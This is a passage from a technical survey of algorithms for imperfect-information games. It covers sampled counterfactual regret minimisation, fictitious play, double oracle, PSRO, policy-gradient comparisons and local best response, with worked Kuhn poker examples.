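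The error averages out over other hands. Four leaves can be reached through player 2's decision, each with probability 1/24. The regret for calling is +1 if player 2 folds against either card, +2 if player 2 calls against the Jack, and −2 if player 2 calls against the King. It is 0 in all other hands. The average is (1 + 1 + 2 − 2)/24 = 1/12, the same regret that full CFR computed.

### Reducing the variance

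The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation in this example is about 0.64, almost eight times the regret it estimates. The weights get larger when a player's current strategy rarely chooses an action. Lanctot and his co-authors therefore had the sampling strategy pick a uniformly random action with probability 0.6 at each decision. With two actions, each then has probability at least 0.3. Two unlikely choices in a row can still have probability 0.3² = 0.09, which gives a weight of about 11, and the weights grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

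Lanctot proves that the regret of external sampling shrinks at the same rate as that of full CFR, while the bound for outcome sampling has an extra factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling a relevant leaf. The proof for outcome sampling uses perfect recall a second time and groups information sets by the player's earlier actions, as in the definition of M. One sampled hand can pass through at most one set in each group, because the player's list of earlier actions gets longer with every decision.

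*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) separates the payoff estimate from the learning rule. When the opponent's strategy y is fixed, a player's payoffs in the sequence form are given by the vector g = Ay, where A is the player's payoff matrix. Any method that minimises regret using g also works with an unbiased estimate of g, but this adds an error term that grows with the range of the estimates. For a failure probability f, this term is proportional to √ln(1/f), whereas Lanctot's bound contains 1/√f. At f = 1/10,000, the two factors are about 3 and 100.

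Farina and colleagues also propose balanced sampling, which chooses actions in proportion to the size of the subtree below them. In Kuhn poker, player 1 would check with probability 2/3 and then call or fold with equal probability. The sequences bet, check-call and check-fold would each have probability 1/3, so no weight would exceed 3. Choosing uniformly at each decision would give check-call and check-fold probability 1/4 each, and so a weight of 4.

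They tested two other learning rules in place of regret matching. One, follow the regularised leader, picks the strategy that has done best so far, with a penalty for extreme strategies. With external sampling, it beat MCCFR clearly in a small pursuit game and slightly in a 13-rank version of Leduc poker. With outcome sampling, MCCFR was usually better. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, since each ran with four step sizes and only the best counted.

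#### Baselines

A baseline b(a) is a guess at the value of action a, which Schmid and colleagues brought to MCCFR in 2019. If the sampling strategy chooses a with probability s and then observes the value x, the estimate is

b(a) + (x − b(a)) / s.

If the sampler chooses action a, which it does with probability s, the estimate for a is b(a) + (x − b(a))/s, where x is the sampled value of a and b(a) is a prior guess at that value. If it chooses another action, the estimate for a is b(a). The average is b(a) + s · (x − b(a))/s = x, so even a bad guess introduces no bias. A good guess makes x − b(a) small, so dividing by s adds little variance.

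In the hand above, accurate baselines for player 2 would be −1 for folding and −2 for calling. The estimated regret for calling would be −2 − (−3/2) = −1/2, which is correctly negative because calling against the King is a mistake. Against the Jack it would be +3/2. Each of these two histories has probability 1/12, so the average is still 1/12, with about half the variance. The rest of the variance comes from the deal and whether player 1 bets.

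#### ESCHER

Stephen McAleer and colleagues designed ESCHER (2022) to avoid importance weights. It trains a neural network to estimate the value of each history, with all hidden information visible, and calculates regrets from these estimates instead of the payoff at the end of the game. When updating player i's regrets, ESCHER samples that player's actions from a fixed strategy, such as the uniform one, and the opponent's actions from the opponent's current strategy.

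If the value estimates are accurate, the average result for action a at an information set I is βᵢ(I) · r(I, a), where βᵢ(I) is the fixed strategy's contribution to the probability of reaching I. By perfect recall, this factor is the same for all actions at I and in every iteration. Regret matching uses only the ratios between total regrets, so dividing by βᵢ(I) is unnecessary. With a uniform sampling strategy, the factor is 1/2 for player 1's decision at E.

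Errors in ESCHER's value estimates bias the regrets, whereas errors in a baseline do not. In the 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, ESCHER did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods.

### Learning a best response to a fixed opponent

The regret bound holds whatever the other players do, so it also covers an opponent who never changes strategy. The best single strategy in hindsight is then a best response, and player i's average regret is

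bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ̄ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

If the average regret is below ε, the average strategy is therefore within ε of a best response.

Against the player 2 who bluffs with half of all Jacks, player 1 runs full CFR from a uniform start. At E, calling is worth −1/2 and folding −3/4, so player 1 always calls from the second iteration on. Checking the Queen also beats betting it from the start. The average strategy still includes the first iteration, so after T iterations it folds at E with probability 1/(4T − 2), which is 1/38 after ten iterations.

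With outcome sampling, player 1 doesn't need to know player 2's strategy. Player 2's probabilities cancel in the weight, so player 1 can learn from the payoffs and the probabilities of player 1's own actions. Player 1 can therefore learn against a program whose code is secret, but must keep exploring, which costs money.

### A hidden coin between equilibrium and best response

A best response to a model of the opponent can lose heavily if the model is wrong. An equilibrium strategy is safe but may win little from a weak opponent. The restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2008, lies between the two. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game that starts with a hidden coin toss. With probability p, player 2 must play the model σ_fix. Otherwise player 2 may play any strategy σ₂. Player 1 does not see the coin, so player 1 in effect faces the mixture

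pσ_fix + (1 − p)σ₂.

At p = 0 this is the original game, and player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy. At p = 1, player 1 plays a best response to the model.

Suppose the model in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium except that it never bluffs with a Jack. A free player 2 can bluff with every Jack, so the overall bluffing rate is at most 1 − p. For p below 2/3, player 2 can still reach the equilibrium rate of 1/3, so player 1 should keep to an equilibrium strategy. Above 2/3, player 2 cannot bluff often enough, so player 1 switches to the best response from the earlier example, which bets every King and folds every Queen to a bet. Player 1 also adds a bluff with one Jack in three.

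This strategy still earns the full 1/18 of a chip per hand against the model, but an opponent who bluffs with every Jack can win 5/18 per hand from it. Losses can be even larger at p = 1. Betting a Jack earns as much against the model as checking it, so a best response may bet every Jack, and a well-informed opponent then wins 1/2 per hand. Setting p slightly below 1 prevents this without reducing winnings against the model.

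Ponsen and colleagues solve the modified game with outcome sampling and call the method Monte Carlo restricted Nash response (MCRNR). They measured the trade-off in one-card poker, Goofspiel, Princess and Monster, and the dice game Bluff, using eight values of p and exact models of the opponents. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 noticeably increased winnings from the modelled opponent and made the strategy only slightly more exploitable. They recommend values above 0.9 only if winning from this opponent matters much more than safety. In every game except Bluff, the trade-off changed sharply between p = 0.97 and p = 1. Sampling also gave better approximations than full-tree CFR in the same time, especially early on.

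### Tree search and regret minimisation in poker

Ponsen and colleagues also compared MCCFR with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go programs of that period. Tree search records the average payoff v of each action and chooses the action with the highest

v + C · √(ln n_I / n_a),

where n_I counts the visits to the information set and n_a counts how often the program has chosen a there. The second term favours actions it has rarely tried. At the end, the visit counts give the probabilities of a mixed strategy. The method converges to an equilibrium when nothing is hidden, but it has no such guarantee in poker.

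In Kuhn poker, whose equilibria are known, MCCFR's errors fell close to zero. Tree search settled slightly away from equilibrium. It still sometimes chose actions that are never better than the alternative, such as calling with a Jack, but it did so less and less often.

For limit hold'em, both methods grouped hands into ten buckets and discarded the buckets from earlier rounds, which removes MCCFR's convergence guarantee. Against a precomputed near-equilibrium strategy, tree search improved quickly and then levelled off, while MCCFR started more slowly but eventually did better. MCCFR's iterations also took longer, so tree search's early advantage was larger in computing time than in iterations. The near-equilibrium strategy was also computed using MCCFR with ten buckets, so the test provides little evidence about performance against opponents who see their exact cards.

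The programs then played 10,000 hands against each of two others. Poki follows hand-written rules with some randomness, and Sparbot plays an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game. For MCRNR, the researchers watched about 20,000 hands of each opponent and trained a decision tree to predict its actions from five features, such as the number of raises so far. They set p to 0.75 and, unlike in the original method, applied it separately at each information set. The results below are in milliblinds per hand, with a standard deviation of about 60:

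| Method | Buckets | Against Poki | Against Sparbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10 | +77 | −103 |
| MCCFR | 10 | +59 | −91 |
| MCCFR | 100 | +191 | +46 |
| MCRNR | 10 | +369 | −39 |
| MCRNR | 100 | +482 | +61 |

The results for tree search and MCCFR with ten buckets are too close to tell apart. Against Poki, modelling the opponent helped more than using ten times as many buckets. Against Sparbot, which has fewer weaknesses, the gains from modelling are within the noise. Ponsen and his co-authors did not measure exploitability in hold'em, so the table shows how much the counter-strategies can win without showing how much they could lose. An earlier version of the work, *MCRNR* (Ponsen, Lanctot and de Jong, 2010), notes that all these algorithms need perfect recall for their guarantees, but that giving it up saves a lot of computation with little apparent loss in play.

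### How many plays are enough

In self-play, a program normally knows the rules and both strategies. Under bandit feedback, each player sees only their own information sets, actions and payoffs, and learns the game by playing it. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) and *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) calculate how many plays two such players need before the best-response values against their average strategies sum to at most ε.

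Let X and Y be the numbers of information sets of the two players, N₁ and N₂ their total numbers of actions across those sets, and H the number of moves in a play. Payoffs at each move lie between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the results are as follows:

| Algorithm | Plays needed | Must know the layout of the information sets |
|---|---|---|
| IXOMD (Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) | H²(XN₁ + YN₂)/ε² | no |
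| Balanced OMD (Bai and colleagues) | H³(N₁ + N₂)/ε² | yes |
| Balanced FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | H(N₁ + N₂)/ε² | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | H²(N₁ + N₂)/ε² | no |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H(N₁ + N₂)/ε² | – |

For two players with 1,000 information sets each, two actions at every set, ten moves and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 40 billion plays for IXOMD, 400 million for Balanced OMD, 4 million for Balanced FTRL and 40 million for Adaptive FTRL. The omitted constants and logarithmic factors could change these figures considerably. In Fiegel and colleagues' experiments, the four algorithms performed about equally well.

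All four algorithms divide observed losses by the player's own probability of reaching an information set and acting there. This requires perfect recall, as the sequence form does. To limit the variance, Kozuno and colleagues add a small number γ to the denominator. If the probability is 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the weight falls from 100 to 50. This technique, called implicit exploration, makes the loss estimates slightly too low but allows guarantees that hold with high probability.

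The algorithms with "balanced" in their names also account for the shape of the tree. Under uniform choices, a player visits the information sets in a large subtree much less often than those in a small one. Bai and colleagues correct for this by building balanced exploration into the learning rule. Adaptive FTRL instead estimates the correction during play, but its sample complexity bound has an extra factor of H.

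These results are about average strategies. The players' current strategies may keep circling the equilibrium, and averaging is awkward when a strategy is a neural network. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove that making the current strategies converge takes longer, even in games where each player moves once. If neither player sees the other's actions, the typical error after T plays can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for averages. Reducing the error tenfold then takes at least 10,000 times as many plays, instead of 100 times.

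The proof uses two nearly identical games with two actions per player. In both, player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to choose each action half the time, which gives player 1's two actions the same expected payoff. Player 1 needs a different strategy in each game but can tell the games apart only while player 2 is away from equilibrium. The closer player 2 gets to equilibrium, the less player 1 learns from each play. Average strategies avoid this conflict because the players can explore freely and output a good strategy at the end.

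*The Harder Path* gives two algorithms that match the limit up to constants and logarithms. One switches both players together between exploring and playing their best current estimates, and explores less and less often. The optimal rate for the expected error is slightly better, T^(−1/3). The limit also depends on the opponent's actions being hidden. A player who sees them can estimate every entry of the payoff table to within about T^(−1/2), provided both players use all their actions often enough. However, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains that even with this information, it is very difficult to make the current strategies converge at that rate.

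## Fictitious play, double oracle and the averaging of strategies

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adjusts a strategy a little in every iteration. In each round of fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, every player instead computes a complete best response to the average of the opponents' past strategies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

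Brown's method works on a table of pure strategies, where averaging is easy because a strategy that was the best response in 3 of 10 rounds gets weight 3/10. For a game tree, this table can be exponentially large. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can instead store the average as a behavioural strategy, but averaging the action probabilities at each information set gives the wrong behavioural strategy.

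### The averaging formula

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has used two strategies equally often. One checks a Queen with probability 0.1 and then always calls a bet. The other checks a Queen with probability 0.9 and then always folds to a bet. At E, the decision with a Queen after a check and a bet, the average of the two calling probabilities is 0.5. But nine in ten of the games that reach E come from the strategy that folds. A player who tosses a coin between the two strategies before each game therefore calls at E with probability

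(½ · 0.1 · 1 + ½ · 0.9 · 0) / (½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

Direct averaging would make the player check half the time and then call half the bets, so the sequence "check, then call" would have probability 0.25 instead of the correct 0.05.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, derive the general rule from the sequence form. Let x_σ(I) be the player's own contribution to reaching the information set I under the strategy σ. Now mix σ with another strategy β, using weights 1 − α and α. The mixture reaches I with probability (1 − α)x_σ(I) + αx_β(I), leaving aside chance and the opponents. It reaches I and then plays a with probability (1 − α)x_σ(I)σ(I, a) + αx_β(I)β(I, a). Dividing the second expression by the first and rearranging gives

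σ_new(I, a) = σ(I, a) + λ(I) · (β(I, a) − σ(I, a)),

where λ(I) = αx_β(I) / ((1 − α)x_σ(I) + αx_β(I)).

This is the conversion formula from Kuhn's theorem, applied to a mixture of two strategies. In fictitious play, σ is the average so far, β is the new best response, and α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the next, and so on. The step λ(I) is zero at information sets the best response never reaches, and close to 1 at those it always reaches but the old average rarely did.

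Two rounds of the algorithm on Kuhn poker show both effects. If both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2, player 1's best response is to bet the Queen. Player 2's best response is to bet every card after a check and to call a bet with a Queen or a King. Against player 2's new average, player 1 does equally well with the Queen by betting or by checking and then calling. Suppose the algorithm picks checking and calling.

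| Player 1's strategy | Checks the Queen | Calls at E | Checks and would call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First best response | 0 | never gets there | 0 |
| Second best response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/12 |

The calling probability stays at 1/2 after the first round. In the second round, α = 1/3 and the old average checks the Queen with probability 1/4, so λ(E) = (1/3) / (2/3 · 1/4 + 1/3) = 2/3 and the calling probability rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The first best response may prescribe any action at E without affecting this result. If it prescribed a fold, direct averaging would include that fold and give a calling probability of 1/2 after the second round.

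Heinrich and his co-authors call this method full-width extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. Each round takes time proportional to the number of game states. They compared it with an older version by Ebbe Hendon and colleagues (1996), which uses the same step 1/(t + 1) at every information set. In five runs of 400,000 rounds each on Leduc poker, the older version was noisy, and XFP always came much closer to equilibrium.

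Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, argues that equal steps can work too. Schulze's program counts how often each action was the best one at an information set, assuming the player follows their current strategy afterwards, and plays actions in proportion to the counts. The result is no longer the average of past strategies. Schulze offers a proof that it converges to equilibrium, but the proof relies on a convexity property that Schulze states without deriving. In the one poker game used to compare them, the method did about as well as XFP and CFR. Schulze says the proof also covers equal steps towards full best responses, the version that did badly in Leduc poker. Counting has a practical advantage over XFP's weighted formula, whose rounding errors built up until the probabilities no longer added up to 1, so Schulze had to rescale them in every round.

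### Learning from sampled games

XFP still visits every game state in each round. Heinrich and colleagues' other algorithm, fictitious self-play (FSP), learns the average strategy and the best response from sampled games.

To learn the average, a player draws one past strategy at the start of each game, with probability equal to its weight, follows it to the end and records every action. A learning program then copies the recorded frequency of each action at each information set. It needs no reach probabilities, because a strategy that reaches a decision more often also leaves more records there. Suppose player 1 has the Queen in 1,000 games and player 2 bets after every check. In 500 games, player 1 follows the strategy that usually bets, so he checks in only 50 and calls each time. In the other 500, he follows the second strategy, checks in 450 and folds each time. The record at E contains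 50 calls in 500 decisions, which gives the correct frequency of 0.1. If he drew a new strategy at every decision, half the actions at E would be calls.

For this to work, the opponents must play the same way against each of the past strategies and give every action a positive probability, so that the records cover the whole tree. In practice, FSP samples against the opponents' current average. This concentrates the data on likely situations, but the average changes from round to round, which introduces bias. Heinrich and colleagues expect the bias to fade as the average changes more slowly.

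FSP finds the best response by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the payoffs of its own actions. Standard methods apply because the opponents are fixed. FSP uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action at each information set. This method can learn about the best strategy from games played with a different one. The player needs a simulator of the game but doesn't need to know the opponents' strategies.

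### How much error the theorem allows

Learned best responses are never exact. Heinrich and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem by David Leslie and Edmund Collins (2006), under which fictitious play still converges if the response in round t is within εₜ of the best possible payoff and εₜ tends to zero. The error εₜ can be arbitrarily large at first and shrink at any rate, but the theorem does not cover an error that stays at a fixed level. The step sizes must also tend to zero while adding up to infinity, as 1/t does. The theorem also allows errors in the learned average, provided their accumulated effect vanishes.

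The learner does not have to start again in each round. Suppose a response is within ε of the best against the opponent's current average. The next average gives weight 1 − α to the current one and α to the opponent's new strategy. If R is the range of payoffs, the old response can lose at most ε on the first part and R on the second, so it falls short of the best by at most

(1 − α)ε + αR.

With R = 4 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.09 when α = 1/100 and 0.0504 when α = 1/10,000. The amount of repair needed keeps falling, which suggests that a fixed amount of learning per round might be enough. Heinrich and colleagues leave this question open.

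XFP and FSP each ran for 300 seconds on several poker games. XFP clearly did better in standard six-card Leduc poker, but learned more slowly than FSP in a 60-card version. XFP's work per round grows with the square of the number of cards, while the number of information sets FSP has to learn grows only linearly.

The difference was larger in River poker, which reproduces the last betting round of limit hold'em and has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information sets. In one version, an expert supplied realistic beliefs about which hands the players would hold by then. The sum of the two best-response values fell to 0.11 after 30 seconds of FSP, but was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds of XFP. FSP also did much better with these beliefs than when every hand was equally likely, because it mostly samples likely hands. XFP gained almost nothing from them, since it visits every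 state either way.

### Neural fictitious self-play

FSP kept a separate entry for every information set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) replaced these entries with two neural networks per player and called the method neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). One network learns the best response by Q-learning from recent games, and the other learns the average strategy by imitating the player's past best responses.

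At the start of each game, the player chooses to follow the best-response network with probability η = 0.1 and the average network otherwise. It stores its actions for imitation only in games where it follows the best-response network. If players always followed their average networks, those networks would have no best-response play to imitate.

The memory for imitation has a fixed size, so NFSP uses reservoir sampling to choose which actions to keep. Once a memory of size m is full, the t-th action enters with probability m/t and replaces a random entry. Every action so far is then equally likely to be in the memory, which reproduces the equal weights of fictitious play. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent actions, learning in Leduc poker diverged. Learning stopped improving early with η = 0.5.

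The full method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, which XFP typically needs about 1,000 rounds to reach. Ordinary deep Q-learning and the average of its past behaviour both remained highly exploitable. Heinrich and Silver also added noise to XFP's exact best responses by sometimes using the value of a random action in the backward pass. More noise made the results worse, but the strategy kept improving at every noise level they tried.

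In limit hold'em, NFSP learned from the raw cards and betting history, without grouping hands into buckets. It lost to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 52, 17 and 14 milliblinds per hand, with margins of error of about 9. Those results are for a version that always takes the average network's most likely action. Against the second of these programs, the average strategy lost by about 50 and the deterministic version by about 20. Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in this game, where a deterministic player could be much easier to exploit.

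### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, including early ones that answered poor strategies. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game, called the metagame, in which each player may choose only from a list of pure strategies. In every round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the metagame, finds each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and adds it to that player's list. It stops when neither player can gain from a best response.

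In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper on the lists, the metagame's equilibrium is always to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors, which beats it. The third metagame is the full game, and in its equilibrium both players choose each option a third of the time.

In a game tree, a player can play the final mixture by drawing one strategy from the list and following it for the whole game. The averaging formula, applied with the equilibrium weights, converts the mixture into a behavioural strategy.

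Double oracle always finishes, because every round before the last adds a new pure strategy to at least one list. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that tens or hundreds of rounds usually give strong play even in enormous games. They prove that the worst case is far slower, using a game in which two players secretly pick numbers from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players pick the highest number. But if the highest number on the lists is m, the best response is m + 1, so each round adds only the next number.

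The players can enter their numbers as k binary digits, one at a time, so a game with n = 2ᵏ numbers needs only about k states. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 numbers. If both players start with random numbers, there is a 1/4 chance that both are in the lower half, in which case double oracle needs more than 500,000 rounds.

This example relies on a compact description in which different sequences of digits lead to the same state. Written as a game tree, the game would be exponentially large, so Zhang and Sandholm give another example for trees. Chance picks one of k situations, which both players see, and each player then chooses 0 or 1. In one situation, player 2 wins if the choices differ. In all the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays 1. An equilibrium needs only two pure strategies per player, but each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies, because a pure strategy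 specifies a choice in all k situations. Many best responses differ only in situations that do not matter at that point. If the algorithm keeps picking unhelpful ones, it needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds.

For trees, the bound assumes the worst starting strategies and the worst choice whenever there are several equilibria or best responses. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on trees without these assumptions. Their example would no longer take exponentially many rounds if a best response were added only when it improved the payoff by some minimum amount. Two variants, sequence-form double oracle and extensive-form double oracle, are guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree.

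Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a polynomial rate, and Zhang and Sandholm call this one of the oldest open problems in game theory. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan showed in 2014 that the conjecture fails if an adversary can break ties between best responses.

### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle requires exact best responses and an exact payoff table. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates both. It uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses and fills in the payoff table by playing the listed strategies against each other, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains. The designer can also choose how to weight the strategies. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026)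 lists two common choices: equilibrium weights, as in double oracle, and equal weights, as in fictitious play.

Filling in the table takes more games as the lists grow. Going from 50 to 51 strategies per player adds 51² − 50² = 101 entries, which takes 101,000 games at 1,000 games per entry. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that these simulations take up most of PSRO's running time. Their version removes the simulations and keeps only a limited number of strategies.

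The equilibrium of the metagame may also be a poor choice among the mixtures that the lists allow. In the rock-paper-scissors example, when the lists contained only rock and paper, the equilibrium was to play paper every time, which loses every game to scissors. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third would lose at most 1/3 per game on average. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses regret minimisation to find a mixture whose exploitability is close to the lowest that the listed strategies allow.

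### Seven learning algorithms on five games

NFSP and PSRO were developed because naive self-play can fail badly when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps improving against its own current strategy can cycle forever. Rudolph and colleagues asked whether a simpler remedy works equally well. Their library computes exact exploitability for Liar's Dice and four board games with hidden moves.

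They tested policy-gradient methods, which train a network by making actions more likely when they lead to higher payoffs. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), one of these methods, picks the next strategy σ at each information set to maximise

E[q(a)] − c · KL(σ, ρ) − (1/s) · KL(σ, σₜ),

where q(a) is the value of action a, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The term with c pulls the strategy towards a reference ρ, usually the uniform distribution, which dampens the cycles. The last term keeps the new strategy close to the current one, σₜ. Standard methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and phasic policy gradient (PPG) have similar ingredients, including an entropy bonus that rewards more random play. Rudolph and colleagues therefore predicted that they would do well too, if properly tuned. All three methods output their current strategy, so there is no average to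 compute.

The comparison also included NFSP, PSRO, the regret-based method ESCHER, and R-NaD, a specialised policy-gradient method developed for the board game Stratego. Each of the seven algorithms trained on each game with 50 random settings and three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. The five best settings for each algorithm and game were then retrained with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs, because the best of 50 results is partly luck.

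PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO found an equilibrium of dark Hex in some runs but did poorly in the other board games. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

Tuning may explain why earlier papers found PPO weak. The best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues centred their search for the coefficient on 0.05, a value from earlier work on MMD, but started most other settings from library defaults. Centring the search on 0.05 gave the policy-gradient methods a good starting point for the setting that mattered most.

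PSRO might have done poorly because each best response got too little training, so Rudolph and colleagues tried 20 times as much. The results got worse in all four board games. In abrupt dark Hex, the exploitability achieved by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 means losing every game to a best response. This is probably because longer training allows fewer rounds within the 10 million steps.

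Fictitious play is also slow in these games when the best responses are exact. After 512 iterations without neural networks or sampling, the exploitability was as follows:

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |

Discounted CFR gives less weight to regrets from early iterations. In ordinary dark Hex, all three methods reached practically zero.

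Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar. The study includes only one regret-based method and only the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants of those two exist. Better settings may lie outside the search range. Preliminary tests also suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

### Later tests

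The experiments in *NashPG* agree with the 2025 comparison: NFSP and PSRO often converged more slowly than the paper's regularised policy-gradient method. The 2025 comparison may have disadvantaged NFSP and PSRO by using deep Q-learning, an older method than PPO, to learn their best responses. But in *BluffJAX* (2026), NFSP with PPO usually failed to break even at two-player Texas hold'em against ReBeL, a program that combines neural networks with search, despite training on twice as many samples. This result weakens the case for NFSP, but it does not show that policy gradients are the best alternative, since Rudolph and colleagues did not test search methods.

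Regret-based methods have also advanced. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) presents two new neural versions of CFR that beat various rule-based players in a shortened form of hold'em. It reports poor results for NFSP and two older policy-gradient methods, but a fair test would have to compare the new versions with well-tuned PPO.

Fan and Farina returned to three of the five games in 2026. Their tuned PPO-style baselines were already less exploitable than Rudolph and colleagues' programs, which supports the point about tuning. They compared only policy-gradient methods, so their results do not show whether NFSP or PSRO would have improved as much with tuning. In the fighting game from *FootsiesGym* (2026), PPO did about equally well with a fixed entropy bonus and with one that shrank during training.

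Convergence proofs have begun to follow these experiments. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu et al., 2025) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play passes close to an equilibrium of a regularised game. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) also proves convergence, even though expected payoffs are not a concave function of behavioural strategies.

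Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, accept the result of the 2025 comparison but find a weakness in the entropy bonus. It pulls the strategy towards all actions equally, including those that no sensible player would use. Their method, PPO-EMAg, pulls towards a moving average of the network's own past weights instead:

θ_avg ← (1 − τ)θ_avg + τθ,

where θ stands for the current weights and τ is a small step. As the network stops using a bad action, the average gradually forgets it too.

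The tests included the grid-walk games of Lanier and colleagues, where most sequences of moves end in a forfeit. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, PPO-EMAg converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a steadily shrinking entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million steps. Averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its past strategies, because the action probabilities are not linear in the weights, and Kuhn's theorem does not apply. But the network with averaged weights was usually less exploitable than the current network.

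## Learned best responses in games too large to traverse

Nobody can compute an exact best response to a no-limit hold'em or Go program, because these games have too many positions to visit. Researchers instead build or train an opponent to beat the program and measure how much that opponent wins.

### What a win proves

A best response earns the most that any strategy can earn against σ₋ᵢ. Any other response β therefore satisfies

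uᵢ(β, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ).

The average winnings of β are a lower bound on those of a best response, however researchers found β, provided that it follows the rules and acts only on what the player can see. If β wins 100 milliblinds per hand on average, a best response wins at least 100.

The average itself has to come from play. Suppose β plays n new games, and its winnings have mean X̄ and standard deviation s. For large n, one can say with about 97.5% confidence that

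bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) > X̄ − 1.96 · s/√n.

The games used to evaluate a response must be new, because a response usually scores higher on the games used to choose it than it would on others. This also applies to choosing the best of several trained responses.

A low figure proves very little, because β may be a poor response. In Kuhn poker, a best response to the player 2 who bluffs with half of all Jacks earns 0 per hand. A response that is otherwise optimal but folds a Queen to a bet earns −1/12, which is less than the −1/18 that equilibrium play guarantees, so testing player 2 with it would reveal no weakness. Showing that a strategy is safe requires an upper limit on what any response could earn, which no number of games against one response can provide.

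### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces local best response (LBR), a simple response that needs no training. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can query, and it computes the exact probability of each pair of cards the program might hold. It starts by giving every pair equal probability. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

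To choose an action, LBR looks only one move ahead. It assumes that after its action the program either folds at once or both players check and call to the end. Let w be LBR's chance of winning the showdown and c the number of chips it must add to call. Measured against folding, which counts as 0, calling is worth

w · pot − (1 − w) · c.

If LBR raises by a, the program folds with some probability f. Let w′ be LBR's chance of beating the hands that do not fold. The raise is worth

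f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)].

LBR picks the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above 0.

The same rule can also be applied to Kuhn poker. Against the player 2 who bluffs with half of all Jacks, LBR correctly checks a Queen and then calls a bet. With a King, it values a check at 2 chips, the whole pot, because it assumes that nobody bets afterwards. Player 2 folds to a bet five times in six, so LBR values betting at 5/6 · 2 + 1/6 · 3 = 13/6 and bets. Checking is better, worth 9/4, because player 2 will sometimes bluff. LBR earns −1/36 per hand, halfway between the equilibrium value of −1/18 and the 0 of a best response, so it finds only half of what player 2 loses through the extra bluffs.

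#### What LBR won from poker programs

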